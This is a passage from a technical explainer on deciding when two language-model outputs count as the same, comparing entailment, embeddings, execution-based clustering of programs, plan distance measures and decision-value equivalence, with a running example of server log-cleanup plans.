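Graded equivalence keeps the classifier's probabilities and leaves the decision about sameness until later. One method, which McCabe and colleagues take from earlier work, averages the entailment probabilities in the two directions for each pair. It then computes a fractional number of groups, Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the normalised version of Liu's matrix. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that plan A entails plan B and 0.1 that B entails A, the average is 0.5,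 and the two plans count as 1.33 groups, provided each fully entails itself. In McCabe and colleagues' tests, this count was among the best of 11 scores at flagging wrong answers. It is less useful for a reading list, because a program has to show either one plan or two.

### A comparison with human grouping

McCabe and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate how many kinds of answer a sample misses, but they also compared grouping methods with a person's groups. They used GPT-4-turbo to write questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A person then removed duplicates and unsuitable questions, leaving a set of 131 that they call POTATO. They sampled 100 answers per question from GPT-4o-mini, and one annotator grouped them by meaning.

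The table gives the scores for questions whose answers the annotator put in more than one group. Pair agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the method and the annotator agree. The Fowlkes–Mallows index combines the share of the method's same-group pairs that the annotator also put together and the share of the annotator's same-group pairs that the method also put together. Normalised mutual information measures how much knowing one grouping helps predict the other. All three equal 1 when the groupings are identical.

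| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment classifier, without the question | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
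| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

With a well-chosen radius, embeddings did about as well as the other methods. The radius is a cosine distance, so 0.05 means a similarity of 0.95. At a radius of 0.15, mutual information fell to 0.27. A designer without human labels would have had no easy way to know which radius to use.

These answers were also well suited to embeddings. Any POTATO question can be answered in a word or a few words, and the answers are mostly names, such as a continent, a piece by Beethoven or a programming language. Names of different things share little text that would raise their similarity, and nobody has to decide whether an extra step matters. The near-tie may therefore not hold for plans of a paragraph or more.

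The judge's pair agreement of 84% and the classifier's 94% in the earlier test measure different things. McCabe and colleagues scored pairs after grouping, when one misplaced answer can produce dozens of wrong pairs. GPT-4o-mini is also now an old, small model, and a current judge might do better.

### Separating the comparison from the summary

By 2026, researchers had proposed many ways to turn a pool of answers into an uncertainty score. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (September 2026), Hoche, Guimard and Franchi divide each method into a comparison, which gives a table of scores for every pair of answers, and a summary, which reduces the table to one number. Semantic entropy, for example, compares answers by mutual entailment and summarises them by the entropy of the groups. Hoche et al. argue that most earlier work improved the summary but took the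 comparison from models built for other tasks.

They tested those comparisons on answers to factual questions from NQ-Open. For one test, they had a model replace only the key fact in correct answers, such as changing Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace in "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859". For another, they paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each question. Most tests had 1,000 pairs, but the one on answers with the same ending had 491. The last column gives the scores of an encoder they trained themselves.

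| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Existing comparison | Mean score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | no | sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | no | internal state of a language model | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | yes | entailment classifier | 0.29 | 0.80 |
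| Full-sentence answer and a bare name | yes | entailment classifier | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full-sentence answer and a bare name | yes | sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The sentence encoder gave a mean similarity of 0.91 to answers that contradict each other and 0.36 to answers that agree but differ in form, so any threshold that merges most of the agreeing pairs will also merge most of the contradictory ones. The 0.91 alone would not show much, because some encoders give high scores to almost any pair. The entailment classifier has the opposite weakness and can separate answers that agree. If "who published it in 1859" is added to a correct answer, the longer answer still entails the shorter one, but the shorter one doesn't imply the date, so the two end up in different groups.

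### An encoder that reads the question

Hoche and colleagues address this by training an encoder on the comparison that the task needs. The encoder embeds each answer together with the question, and the program compares embeddings by cosine similarity as usual. Twenty answers take 20 runs of the encoder, while an entailment classifier needs two runs for each pair it compares.

For training data, they sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions, and a second model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of two right answers, a and a⁺, and a wrong answer, a⁻, to the same question. Training minimises

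max(0, cos(a, a⁻) − cos(a, a⁺) + 0.2)

The loss is zero when the two right answers are more similar to each other than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. If the similarity were 0.36 between the two right answers and 0.91 between a right answer and the wrong one, the loss would be 0.75. Because all three answers address the same question and often share most of their wording, the encoder can reduce the loss only by using the part that makes an answer right or wrong.

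The choice of wrong answers used for contrast in training mattered most. A score based on the encoder flagged wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.679 before training and 0.759 after. When the contrasting answers came from other questions, the AUROC reached only 0.705, and with no contrasting answers it fell to 0.650. Removing the question from the encoder's input had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742.

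This training method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is true of "What is the capital of France?" but not of "Name a continent on Earth", and even less so of a request for a plan. Wrong answers can also differ from one another, so the team never used two of them as a matching pair. The encoder still gave a similarity of 0.98 to two sentences that both named Madrid as the capital of France. This single example suggests that it had learned to detect agreement.

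For the main test, Hoche and colleagues put their comparison into seven existing uncertainty scores and left the summaries unchanged. They tested six models, three of which also take images, on three sets of questions each, for 18 combinations. None of the models or question sets were used to train the encoder. The AUROC improved in 120 of the 126 before-and-after tests. The best score with the new comparison had an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the best existing score. Semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The time to compare 20 answers dropped from about 1.2 seconds to 0.03.

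On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with an entailment classifier scored 0.58 in these tests, compared with 0.83 in Kuhn and colleagues' paper. The models differ, but answer length probably explains part of the gap. Kuhn and colleagues showed their model ten example questions with answers of a few words, whereas Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length, and extra detail makes mutual entailment fail. With the trained encoder, the score on TriviaQA was 0.84.

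These results are good evidence that the comparison matters more than the summary for detecting errors. They are weaker evidence about how useful the groups would be to a reader, because the AUROC measures how well a score predicts wrong answers, and Hoche and colleagues did not compare their groups with groups made by people. Forming groups also still requires a threshold. Hoche and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.5 in advance, and a threshold of 0.7 would have raised one group-based score from 0.72 to 0.75.

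### Mutual entailment on the server plans

Plans are instructions, which are neither true nor false, so a program testing for entailment has to treat each one as a statement about what someone does. "The administrator copies the old logs to backup and then deletes them" entails "The administrator deletes the old logs". The second doesn't entail the first, because the administrator could delete the logs without backing them up. Grouping by mutual entailment with an accurate classifier would therefore keep plans A and B apart, as the administrator needs, while grouping by embeddings with a threshold of 0.8 may not.

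The same logic separates "delete the old logs, then check the free space" from "delete the old logs". A language model's plans are often several paragraphs long, and almost every one will contain a command, a date limit or a final check that the others lack. Under strict mutual entailment, 20 such plans could form 20 groups, and the administrator would still have to read them all.

The split is useful when the extra step changes something the administrator would later care about, such as whether a deleted log can be restored or whether the server has to go offline. It is noise when the step leaves the server in the same state, or when any competent administrator would take it anyway. Entailment can't distinguish these cases because it depends on what the texts state, not on what happens when someone follows them. Even the split between A and B could be noise if plan B assumes a backup without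 mentioning it. Entailment grouping fails for program code, but software can run the outputs and compare the results.

An equivalence judge's verdict depends heavily on the wording of the request. The judge could reasonably say yes if asked whether A and B give the same answer to "How can I free up disk space?", since both free the same space by deleting the same files. It should say they differ if asked whether the administrator could restore a log a month later. To ask the second question, the designer has to know in advance that recovery matters.

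Hoche and colleagues' encoder might do worse on this pair than the entailment classifier, though it does better elsewhere. It is trained to place correct answers close together even when one contains extra detail, and a backup step, much like the publication date in the Darwin example, adds a clause to an answer that otherwise matches. Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder only on questions with reference answers, so its behaviour on plans is unknown.

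## Grouping by what outputs do when run

When the outputs are programs, software can compare their results instead of their text. Programs P and Q have behavioural equivalence if they return the same output for every possible input:

P ≡ Q if and only if P(x) = Q(x) for every input x

No algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent for every pair of programs. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M and then returns 0. The second program is equivalent to one that just returns 0 if and only if M always stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether M always stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs. Even programs that always stop usually accept too many inputs to test them all.

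Engineers therefore compare programs on a limited set of test inputs, as they have long done to check compilers against one another. For a pool of programs, the method has four steps:

1. Sample n programs for the same request.
2. Collect m test inputs. A language model can write them, and it doesn't need to know the right answers.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. Each program's m outputs, listed in order, make up its output vector.
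4. Put programs with identical output vectors in one group.

Having matching output vectors is a transitive relation, so the groups don't depend on the order of the programs, and chaining can't occur. The method also avoids comparing pairs. Testing 4,000 programs on 100 inputs takes 400,000 runs, while an equivalence judge would need 8 million calls.

### Three programs and a fourth input

Suppose the server's administrator asks for a program that takes a list of log ages in days and counts the logs older than 30 days. The model writes three:

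| Program | [10, 45] | [31, 90, 2] | [ ] | [30, 60] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: count the ages above 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Q: count the ages of 30 or more | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| R: subtract the number of ages up to 30 from the length of the list | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

All the programs agree on the first three inputs, so they form one group. The fourth input separates Q from P and R. P and Q can differ by a single character (> or >=), and P and R may share little code. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) point out in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* that replacing < with <= may barely move a program's embedding even though it makes a correct program wrong.

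They also give the chance that testing misses such a difference. If two programs disagree on a share δ of the inputs, m random inputs all miss the disagreement with probability

(1 − δ)ᵐ

P and Q give different outputs only on lists that contain a 30. If each list has three ages drawn evenly from 0 to 364, about 0.8% of lists contain one. The chance of missing the difference is then 44% with 100 random lists and 1.6% with 500. Testing on too few inputs leads to merge errors, because matching outputs don't prove that two programs are the same.

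### AlphaCode and functional clustering

DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, made this kind of grouping well known. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a pipeline that samples up to a million programs per problem but may submit only ten. It first discards every program that fails the example tests in the problem statement, which removes about 99% of them but can still leave tens of thousands. A separate model, trained for the task, then writes new test inputs, and the pipeline groups the remaining programs by their outputs on those inputs. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest. Some of the generated inputs break the problem's rules but can still help separate programs.

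For the version of AlphaCode with a billion parameters, grouping raised the share of problems solved from 24.2% to 28.4% when the system drew a million samples. With 1,000 samples, grouping made no real difference (12.4% without it and 12.2% with it). On average, only about ten of 1,000 programs pass the example tests, so the system can often submit all of them.

AlphaCode's developers suggest that starting with the largest group works because correct programs behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. Ravuri and Amarasinghe's method, functional clustering, builds on this idea by treating the largest group's share of the pool as a confidence score. It returns a program from that group if the share reaches a threshold, and otherwise returns nothing.

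Ravuri and Amarasinghe sampled 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku for problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest-style tasks. A randomly chosen program was wrong about 65% of the time. With a threshold that allowed 2% errors among the returned answers, the method answered 36.8% of the problems. At a stricter threshold, it answered 15.6% and made no errors. They tuned the thresholds on these same problems, so the error rates could be higher on new ones. They also left out seven problems that accept several different answers. Including those lowers the 36.8% to 31%.

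In the same data, the largest group was correct on 51% of the problems, but at least one of the 100 programs was correct on 69%. A reader who looked only at the largest group would therefore miss a correct program in a smaller group on about 18% of the problems.

Group size is also a poor guide when a model misunderstands the request in the same way each time. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, four wrong answers passed the confidence threshold, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced all four to misread instructions. Adding one clarifying sentence to each task fixed them. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured how often this happens with two small models, sampling six programs per problem. On easy LiveCodeBench problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, at least five made the same mistake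 in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. With three programs from each model, the figure fell to 6%, partly because any group of five must then include programs from both models.

### Searching for an input that separates two programs

Random lists will often miss the difference between P and Q, but anyone who reads the two programs will immediately try 30. ProbeGen, the method in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025), gives a language model the code of two programs and asks for inputs on which they would behave differently. Software then runs both programs on those inputs. If the outputs match, the model uses them to choose new inputs.

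Allamanis and Yin had models write about 10,000 programs for a Python benchmark and used ProbeGen to compare each program with the benchmark's reference solution. ProbeGen found a significant difference in 24.3% of the programs that had passed the benchmark's own tests. They checked a sample of these differences by hand and judged 77.1% to be real, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%. Grouping programs by ordinary tests therefore merges many that behave differently. In 5.9% of the comparisons, ProbeGen missed a difference that the ordinary tests caught.

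Many differences in output don't matter. One program may return [3, 4] and another [4, 3] when the request didn't specify an order. Two programs may also differ only on impossible inputs, such as a negative number of students. ProbeGen uses a second prompt to discard such cases, and without it, about 43% of the programs that passed the tests would have counted as different. Whether a difference matters can depend on the program's purpose. For example, two programs that counted occurrences of a word disagreed on a text with Greek letters because they converted capital letters differently. Allamanis and Yin note that this might be irrelevant in a student exercise but important in software used in several countries.

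To group a whole pool, ProbeGen starts with all the programs in one group. In each round, it picks two programs from the largest group and searches for an input that separates them. It runs every program on that input and splits any group whose members disagree. After ten rounds, choosing from the largest group raised the share of correct programs from 40.6% to 44.6%. The gain disappeared without the filter for unimportant differences, probably because mistaken splits broke up the groups of correct programs. Using random inputs also produced no gain.

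### An equivalence judge in place of a run

Some code can't be run safely, for example because it needs a private database. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) instead ask an equivalence judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether two programs would return the same outputs for all valid inputs. They compare each new program with one representative of each existing group. Functional entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups, calculated like semantic entropy.

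The team tested the method on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Five models wrote 11 programs for each problem. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for predicting whether a program was correct. The entailment column covers two scores, the entropy and the number of groups.

| Language | Groups from an entailment classifier | Average embedding similarity | Functional entropy |
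|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.67–0.84 |

The entailment classifier did little better than chance because it put all 11 programs in a single group for over 80% of the Python and SQL problems. On long factual answers, it tends to make the opposite error, splitting answers that belong in the same group.

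Bouchard and colleagues then ran the programs to check the judge's groups. In 93% to 97% of the groups with two or more members, all the members gave the same results. That figure measures only merge errors, not the judge's overall agreement with execution. The judge also made split errors, placing 10% to 18% of Python programs with identical outputs outside the group that held most of them. For SQL the figure was 42% to 45%, which is an upper bound because the team knew only whether each query passed or failed and treated all passing queries as equivalent. The SQL figure for merge errors relies on the same rough check.

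A person reading one program per group would therefore see a fair number of duplicates but miss few distinct programs. Bouchard and colleagues still prefer running the programs when good tests and a reliable environment are available.

### Comparing plans by actions, states and causal links

Software can also work out what a plan does if someone describes each step formally. Researchers in automated planning describe an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, proposed comparing such plans in three ways:

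- by the actions they contain;
- by the states they pass through, where a state is the set of facts that hold at one moment;
- by their causal links, each of which records that one action makes a fact true and a later action needs it.

A common way to measure the distance between two plans is to divide the number of items found in only one of them by the number found in at least one. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) does this for actions and causal links.

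The measures can give different results, as with server plans A, B and C. Suppose the possible facts are "logs on the server", "copy elsewhere" and "free space". Only the first is true at the start, and the goal is to make "free space" true.

| Plan | Actions | States after the start | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | copy, delete | logs and copy; copy and space | start→copy, start→delete, delete→goal |
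| B | delete | space | start→delete, delete→goal |
| C | move | copy and space | start→move, move→goal |

Counting the starting state as well, the distances are:

| Pair | Actions | States | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

If a program merges plans at a distance of 0.4 or less, comparing actions keeps all three separate. Comparing states merges A with C, since both end with free space and a copy of the logs. Comparing causal links merges A with B, since the backup contributes nothing to the goal of free space. An administrator who might need an old log would want the grouping by states. That grouping works only because the description includes the fact "copy elsewhere". Without it, all three plans would pass through the same two states, and the distance between them would be 0.

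Action distance also ignores order, as *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) notes. "Copy, then delete" and "delete, then copy" have a distance of 0, although the second plan would leave nothing to copy. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that takes order into account. It divides the squared length of the longest unbroken run of actions that two plans share by the product of the plans' lengths. The two plans above then have a similarity of 1/(2 × 2), or 0.25, while identical plans have a similarity of 1. However, the measure compares only the types of actions, not their objects, so deleting the old logs would match deleting the customer database.

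Zhao and colleagues studied how to choose worked examples that help a language model plan. Similarly worded requests can need very different plans. With a pile of 100 blocks, for instance, putting the top block on the table takes one move, but reaching the bottom block requires moving all the others first. On two of four planning tasks, examples whose requests were worded like the new one helped less than random examples. Examples whose reference plans were similar to the new task's helped more than random ones on all four.

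Srivastava and colleagues tested how well their three measures agree on six package-delivery problems. When they had a planner find plans with different actions, the plans were on average 1.26 times as far apart by states as by actions, and nearly twice as far apart by causal links as by actions. When they required different states instead, the distance by actions was about half the distance by states. So on these problems, different actions usually led to different states, unlike in plans A and C.

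Drawing plans at random and keeping the different ones was also slow. On the hardest problem it took about 6,100 seconds per plan, compared with roughly 180 to 230 seconds when the planner had to avoid resembling its earlier plans. *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators* (2023) returns to choosing from a large set, with methods that pick a varied subset of existing plans either one at a time or by solving an optimisation problem. It adds that planners that search again for each new plan need a formal description of the domain, so they don't work when only a simulator is available.

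### What a run leaves out

Two programs can return the same value but have different side effects. Suppose a fourth program counts the old logs exactly as P does and then deletes them. If the software records only the returned number, the two output vectors will match no matter how many inputs are used. Allamanis and Yin acknowledge that such effects can go unnoticed without strict checks. An engineer who thinks to record the server's files could separate the two programs by adding a list of those files to the output vector after each run.

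An output vector also omits running time. In *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles*, Mahmud, Duan and Yang (2025) compare programs with CrossHair, a tool that analyses two programs' code to find inputs on which they differ. They note that CrossHair can't distinguish binary search from linear search, because both return the same position in a sorted list. In a list of a million entries, binary search checks about 20, while linear search may check them all. Mahmud and colleagues therefore also compare the code's structure.

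Most plans in ordinary language can't be run or simulated. "Ask each team which logs it still needs", for example, has no output vector. If a plan consists of commands, software could run it on a sufficiently realistic copy of the server and compare the disks afterwards. Otherwise someone has to describe the steps formally, or a model has to predict their results. Bouchard and colleagues could find their judge's mistakes by running the programs. But for a plan that people will carry out only once, such as moving a hospital to a new building, nobody can run the alternatives to check whether a judge was right to call them the same.

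## When two options are the same for a decision

We can check whether two programs give the same results by running them, and for some plans we can check using a formal description. Neither check shows whether a difference in results matters to the person choosing. Whether server plans A and B count as one option or two depends on who is choosing and what they need.

### Strict equivalence and equivalence with a tolerance

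Let V(x) be the value of option x to one decision-maker facing one question, on a scale from 0 (the worst result at stake) to 1 (the best). V averages over what might happen, so two options with the same V can still carry different risks. Options x and y have decision equivalence in the strict form if

V(x) = V(y)

and within a tolerance ε if

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ ε

Someone who gets y in place of x loses nothing under the strict form and at most ε under the tolerant one.

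Unlike the strict form, the tolerant form isn't transitive. If three options are worth 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 and ε is 0.05, the middle option matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. A program can still keep the loss within ε by comparing each option it removes directly with the one it shows instead.

The next table gives invented values for how much each of the five server plans is worth to two people. One needs space today, but the new disks in plans D and E would take a week to arrive. The other has no deadline but may need an old log next month.

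| Plan | Needs space today | May need an old log |
|---|---|---|
| A: back up the logs, then delete them | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: delete the logs | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C: move the logs to other storage | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D: enlarge the disk | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| E: attach a second disk | 0.4 | 0.9 |

For the person who needs space, A and B are strictly equivalent, and the groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}. For the person who may need a log, A and B differ by 0.7, and the groups are {A, C, D, E} and {B}. Both people read the same five texts, so no measure computed from the texts alone can match both groupings.

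*GENIE* (2026) accounts for this dependence on the question when it compares stories. One model writes questions about a story request, each tied to a feature such as plot or setting. A second model rates how similar two stories' answers are, and the top rating means that the answers are interchangeable. Each feature has its own score, so two stories can match in plot and differ in setting. Two annotators agreed only moderately on the similarity of the answers, scoring 0.59 over 3,000 pairs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

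A program given V exactly could pick the best option without grouping, so decision equivalence is more useful as a standard for judging a grouping. A designer can also know that a difference leaves V unchanged without knowing V. For example, the name of the backup folder probably doesn't affect V.

A second option can be useful even when it has the same value as the first. A and C are each worth 0.9 to both people, but if the backup drive turns out to be full, someone who saw only A has to start again. The definition applies only to a single choice among options that will work as described.

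### Several people with different concerns

When several people will use the same list, a program can safely replace x with y only if the swap costs each of them at most ε:

|Vᵢ(x) − Vᵢ(y)| ≤ ε for every person i

For the two people in the table, this gives the groups {A, C}, {B} and {D, E}. Neither person's own grouping has all three.

A list that includes one of each person's favourite options can still leave out the best compromise. If the list has only B and D, each person has an option worth 0.9 to them. But if they have to agree on one plan, they must choose between B, which is worth 0.2 to one of them, and D, which is worth 0.4 to the other. Plan A is worth 0.9 to both. The rule above keeps A or an equivalent, so the value of the best compromise falls by at most ε, whether the group judges a plan by its average value or by its value to the person who likes it least.

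Comparing averages isn't enough to show that two plans are the same for a decision. Suppose another plan, "ask each team which logs it still needs", is worth 0.2 to the person in a hurry and 0.9 to the one who may need a log. Its average is 0.55, the same as plan B's, but each person's values for the two plans differ by 0.7.

Protecting everyone makes the list longer. Five independent yes-or-no concerns can divide a pool into 2⁵ = 32 groups, more than the administrator's 20 plans. The designer may have to decide whose concerns count, or raise ε.

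People's opinions of an idea can mention concerns that divide them, which the idea's text may not. Shin, Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Asynchronous Idea Generation and Selection with Chatbots*, had 48 people develop ideas in groups, each working separately with a chatbot. When participants evaluated an idea, the chatbot showed them the group members' opinions that differed most from their own. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like to try the idea. Ratings like these, kept separately for each person, roughly measure Vᵢ.

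### Whether a reader gains from a second answer

Reader-judged equivalence is the closest thing to decision equivalence that has been measured. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) treats two outputs as different if someone who has seen one "would likely benefit from seeing the other". Under this definition, recommendations of two different cars are different, but two stories with the same plot and different character names are the same.

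The benchmark has 1,100 requests that each have many good answers, 100 written by the team and 1,000 taken from people's conversations with ChatGPT. To automate the judgement, the team labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier matched the human labels 79% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.811. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. An appendix to the paper gives the accuracy as 71%. With only 100 test pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 79% runs from about 70% to 86%, so the test is too small to show which figure is closer to the classifier's true accuracy.

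Other models have not done better on these labels. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a newer classifier, trained on the same data, that reached 78%. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both now old models, agreed with people less often than either classifier when used as equivalence judges. The newer classifier's input includes the two outputs but not the request, so its result can't depend on what the reader asked for.

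NoveltyBench's software groups outputs by comparing each new one with a random member of each existing group and adding it to the first group that matches. If the classifier gave the wrong verdict in 21% of comparisons, independently each time, ten copies of the same answer would form 2.1 groups on average, and ten entirely different answers would form 5.4. The published averages for different models range from 1.76 to 6.74, so some fall below 2.1 and some above 5.4. The classifier therefore seems to err less on clear cases and more on borderline pairs, the ones a designer most needs it to get right.

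Zhang and colleagues also measure how much a reader gains from a whole sequence of outputs. They assume that after each output the reader asks for another with probability p, set at 0.8. Output i has a quality score uᵢ from 1 to 10 and belongs to group cᵢ. Cumulative utility over k outputs is

utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · new(i) · uᵢ

where new(i) is 1 if no earlier output belongs to group cᵢ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that ten outputs all have a quality of 8. If they all belong to different groups, the utility is 8. If they form three groups that first appear in positions 1, 3 and 6, it's 3.5. Moving one representative of each group to the front raises it to 4.4, which is the benefit of removing duplicates under this model of a reader. The formula gives no credit for a later output that says the same thing better.

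Of the 20 models tested in early 2025, 12 gave fewer than three distinct answers on average in ten samples. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Small models varied more, but the extra variety was not always useful. Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers, 6.74, but a lower cumulative utility than GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of eight human writers when they could see their previous answers and had to give a different one.

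The NoveltyBench website lists every model's count as one higher than in the paper. A December 2025 rerun using Inspect Evals' separate implementation of *NoveltyBench* supports the paper's numbers. It found 2.62 distinct answers for GPT-4o mini, compared with 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the website.

Newer results are mixed. In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 3.09 distinct answers for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 7.35 for a version of Llama 3.1 trained for diversity. The Llama score rose to 7.67 when their software gave the model ideas from web searches on random nouns. The most capable models still tend to give conventional answers. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, those from small open models averaged 2.33 bits of surprise relative to the other models' answers, and those from leading American models averaged 1.54. The GPT-6 models scored between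 1.37 and 1.60. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* found that the gap in variety between people's ideas and a model's default output roughly doubled when a newer model replaced GPT-4o.

Reader-judged equivalence differs from decision equivalence in two ways. The benchmark's own team assigned the labels by imagining a typical user, so the labels can't show whether a particular administrator needs the logs. A single verdict of "same" or "different" also can't record that the benefit of seeing a second output can depend on which one came first. Someone who has read plan B learns from plan A that a backup is possible, but someone who has read A learns little from B.

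### Whether diversity scores agree with people

Zhang and colleagues trained their own classifier partly because earlier work had found that automatic measures of diversity often don't match human judgments. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested such measures on sets of answers whose variety they controlled. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a text, as different as possible. Each worker then picked one response and reworded it five times without changing its content. A good measure of content diversity should give the first set a high score and the second a low one, even though the wording varies in both.

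The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the type of set, over 200 sets per task. Because there are only two types of set, even a perfect measure would reach about 0.87.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
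| Human ratings of the set | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings came much closer to the human ratings than word counts did. With the best threshold for each task, they identified the type of set correctly 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 81% to 95% for human ratings. The encoder is from 2019, and a current one might do better. But the test is fairly easy, since it contrasts five different ideas with five rewordings of one idea, while a program that groups plans has to detect a single added step.

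In another test, Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature of two language models from the same period. Word counts tracked the temperature better than human ratings did, which suggests that temperature mainly changed the wording. A designer who checked a diversity measure only by raising the temperature could therefore choose one that doesn't measure differences in content.

A model can also score high on embedding distance and still repeat itself across outputs. In the Divergent Association Task, a psychological test, a person or model names ten nouns that are as different as possible, and the score is the average distance between the nouns' embeddings. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) found that neither this test nor three related ones significantly predicted how varied a model's outputs were on NoveltyBench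 or a similar benchmark. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the test, but it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. A simple program that picked words by embedding distance scored 94.1, above the averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Because the test measures variety within one output, these results give little evidence about whether embeddings can group a pool of outputs, but they do show that maximising embedding distance may not increase variety between outputs.

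### The argument for grouping by embeddings

A designer who groups plans by embedding distance and expects to lose little of value relies on three premises:

1. Outputs with close embeddings have close content.
2. Outputs with close content have close consequences.
3. Outputs with close consequences have close value.

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that a text and its opposite can have nearly the same embedding. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug". A defender can reply that embeddings usually follow content, as in Tevet and Berant's test, and that better training can correct some failures, as Hoche and colleagues showed for factual answers. The premise is therefore reasonable for most pairs, but the reader needs it to hold for the best option in the pool, which may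 be the unusual one.

Premise 2 fails when a small change in a text has a large effect. The log-counting programs P and Q differed by one character, and plans A and B differ by one clause. This is less of a concern when experienced people carry out the plan, because people rarely follow instructions mechanically. A careful administrator told to delete the logs might back them up anyway, and would ignore most differences in phrasing. The concern is much greater when software executes the commands as written.

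Premise 3 fails when a small difference in consequences makes a large difference in value. Suppose an upgrade needs 50 GB of free space. Plans that free 49 GB and 50 GB have almost the same consequences for the disk, but only the second allows the upgrade to go ahead. Counting the upgrade's success as a consequence preserves premise 3 but creates an exception to premise 2, because two nearly identical plans then have very different consequences.

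Even if all three premises hold, "close" has to mean a definite amount at each step. Suppose the distance in content is at most L₁ times the distance in embeddings, the distance in consequences is at most L₂ times the distance in content, and the difference in value is at most L₃ times the distance in consequences. The difference in value is then at most L₁L₂L₃ times the distance in embeddings. If each factor is 2, two outputs can differ in value by up to eight times their embedding distance.

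### How much value a shorter list can lose

Call the combined factor L. The three premises then become one condition,

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

where d is the ordinary distance between embeddings of length 1. Suppose also that every option the program removes lies within a distance r of one that it shows. These two conditions limit how much a reader can lose.

Let x* be the best option in the pool. If the list includes x*, the reader loses nothing. Otherwise, the list includes some y within r of x*, and

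V(y) ≥ V(x*) − L · d(x*, y) ≥ V(x*) − Lr

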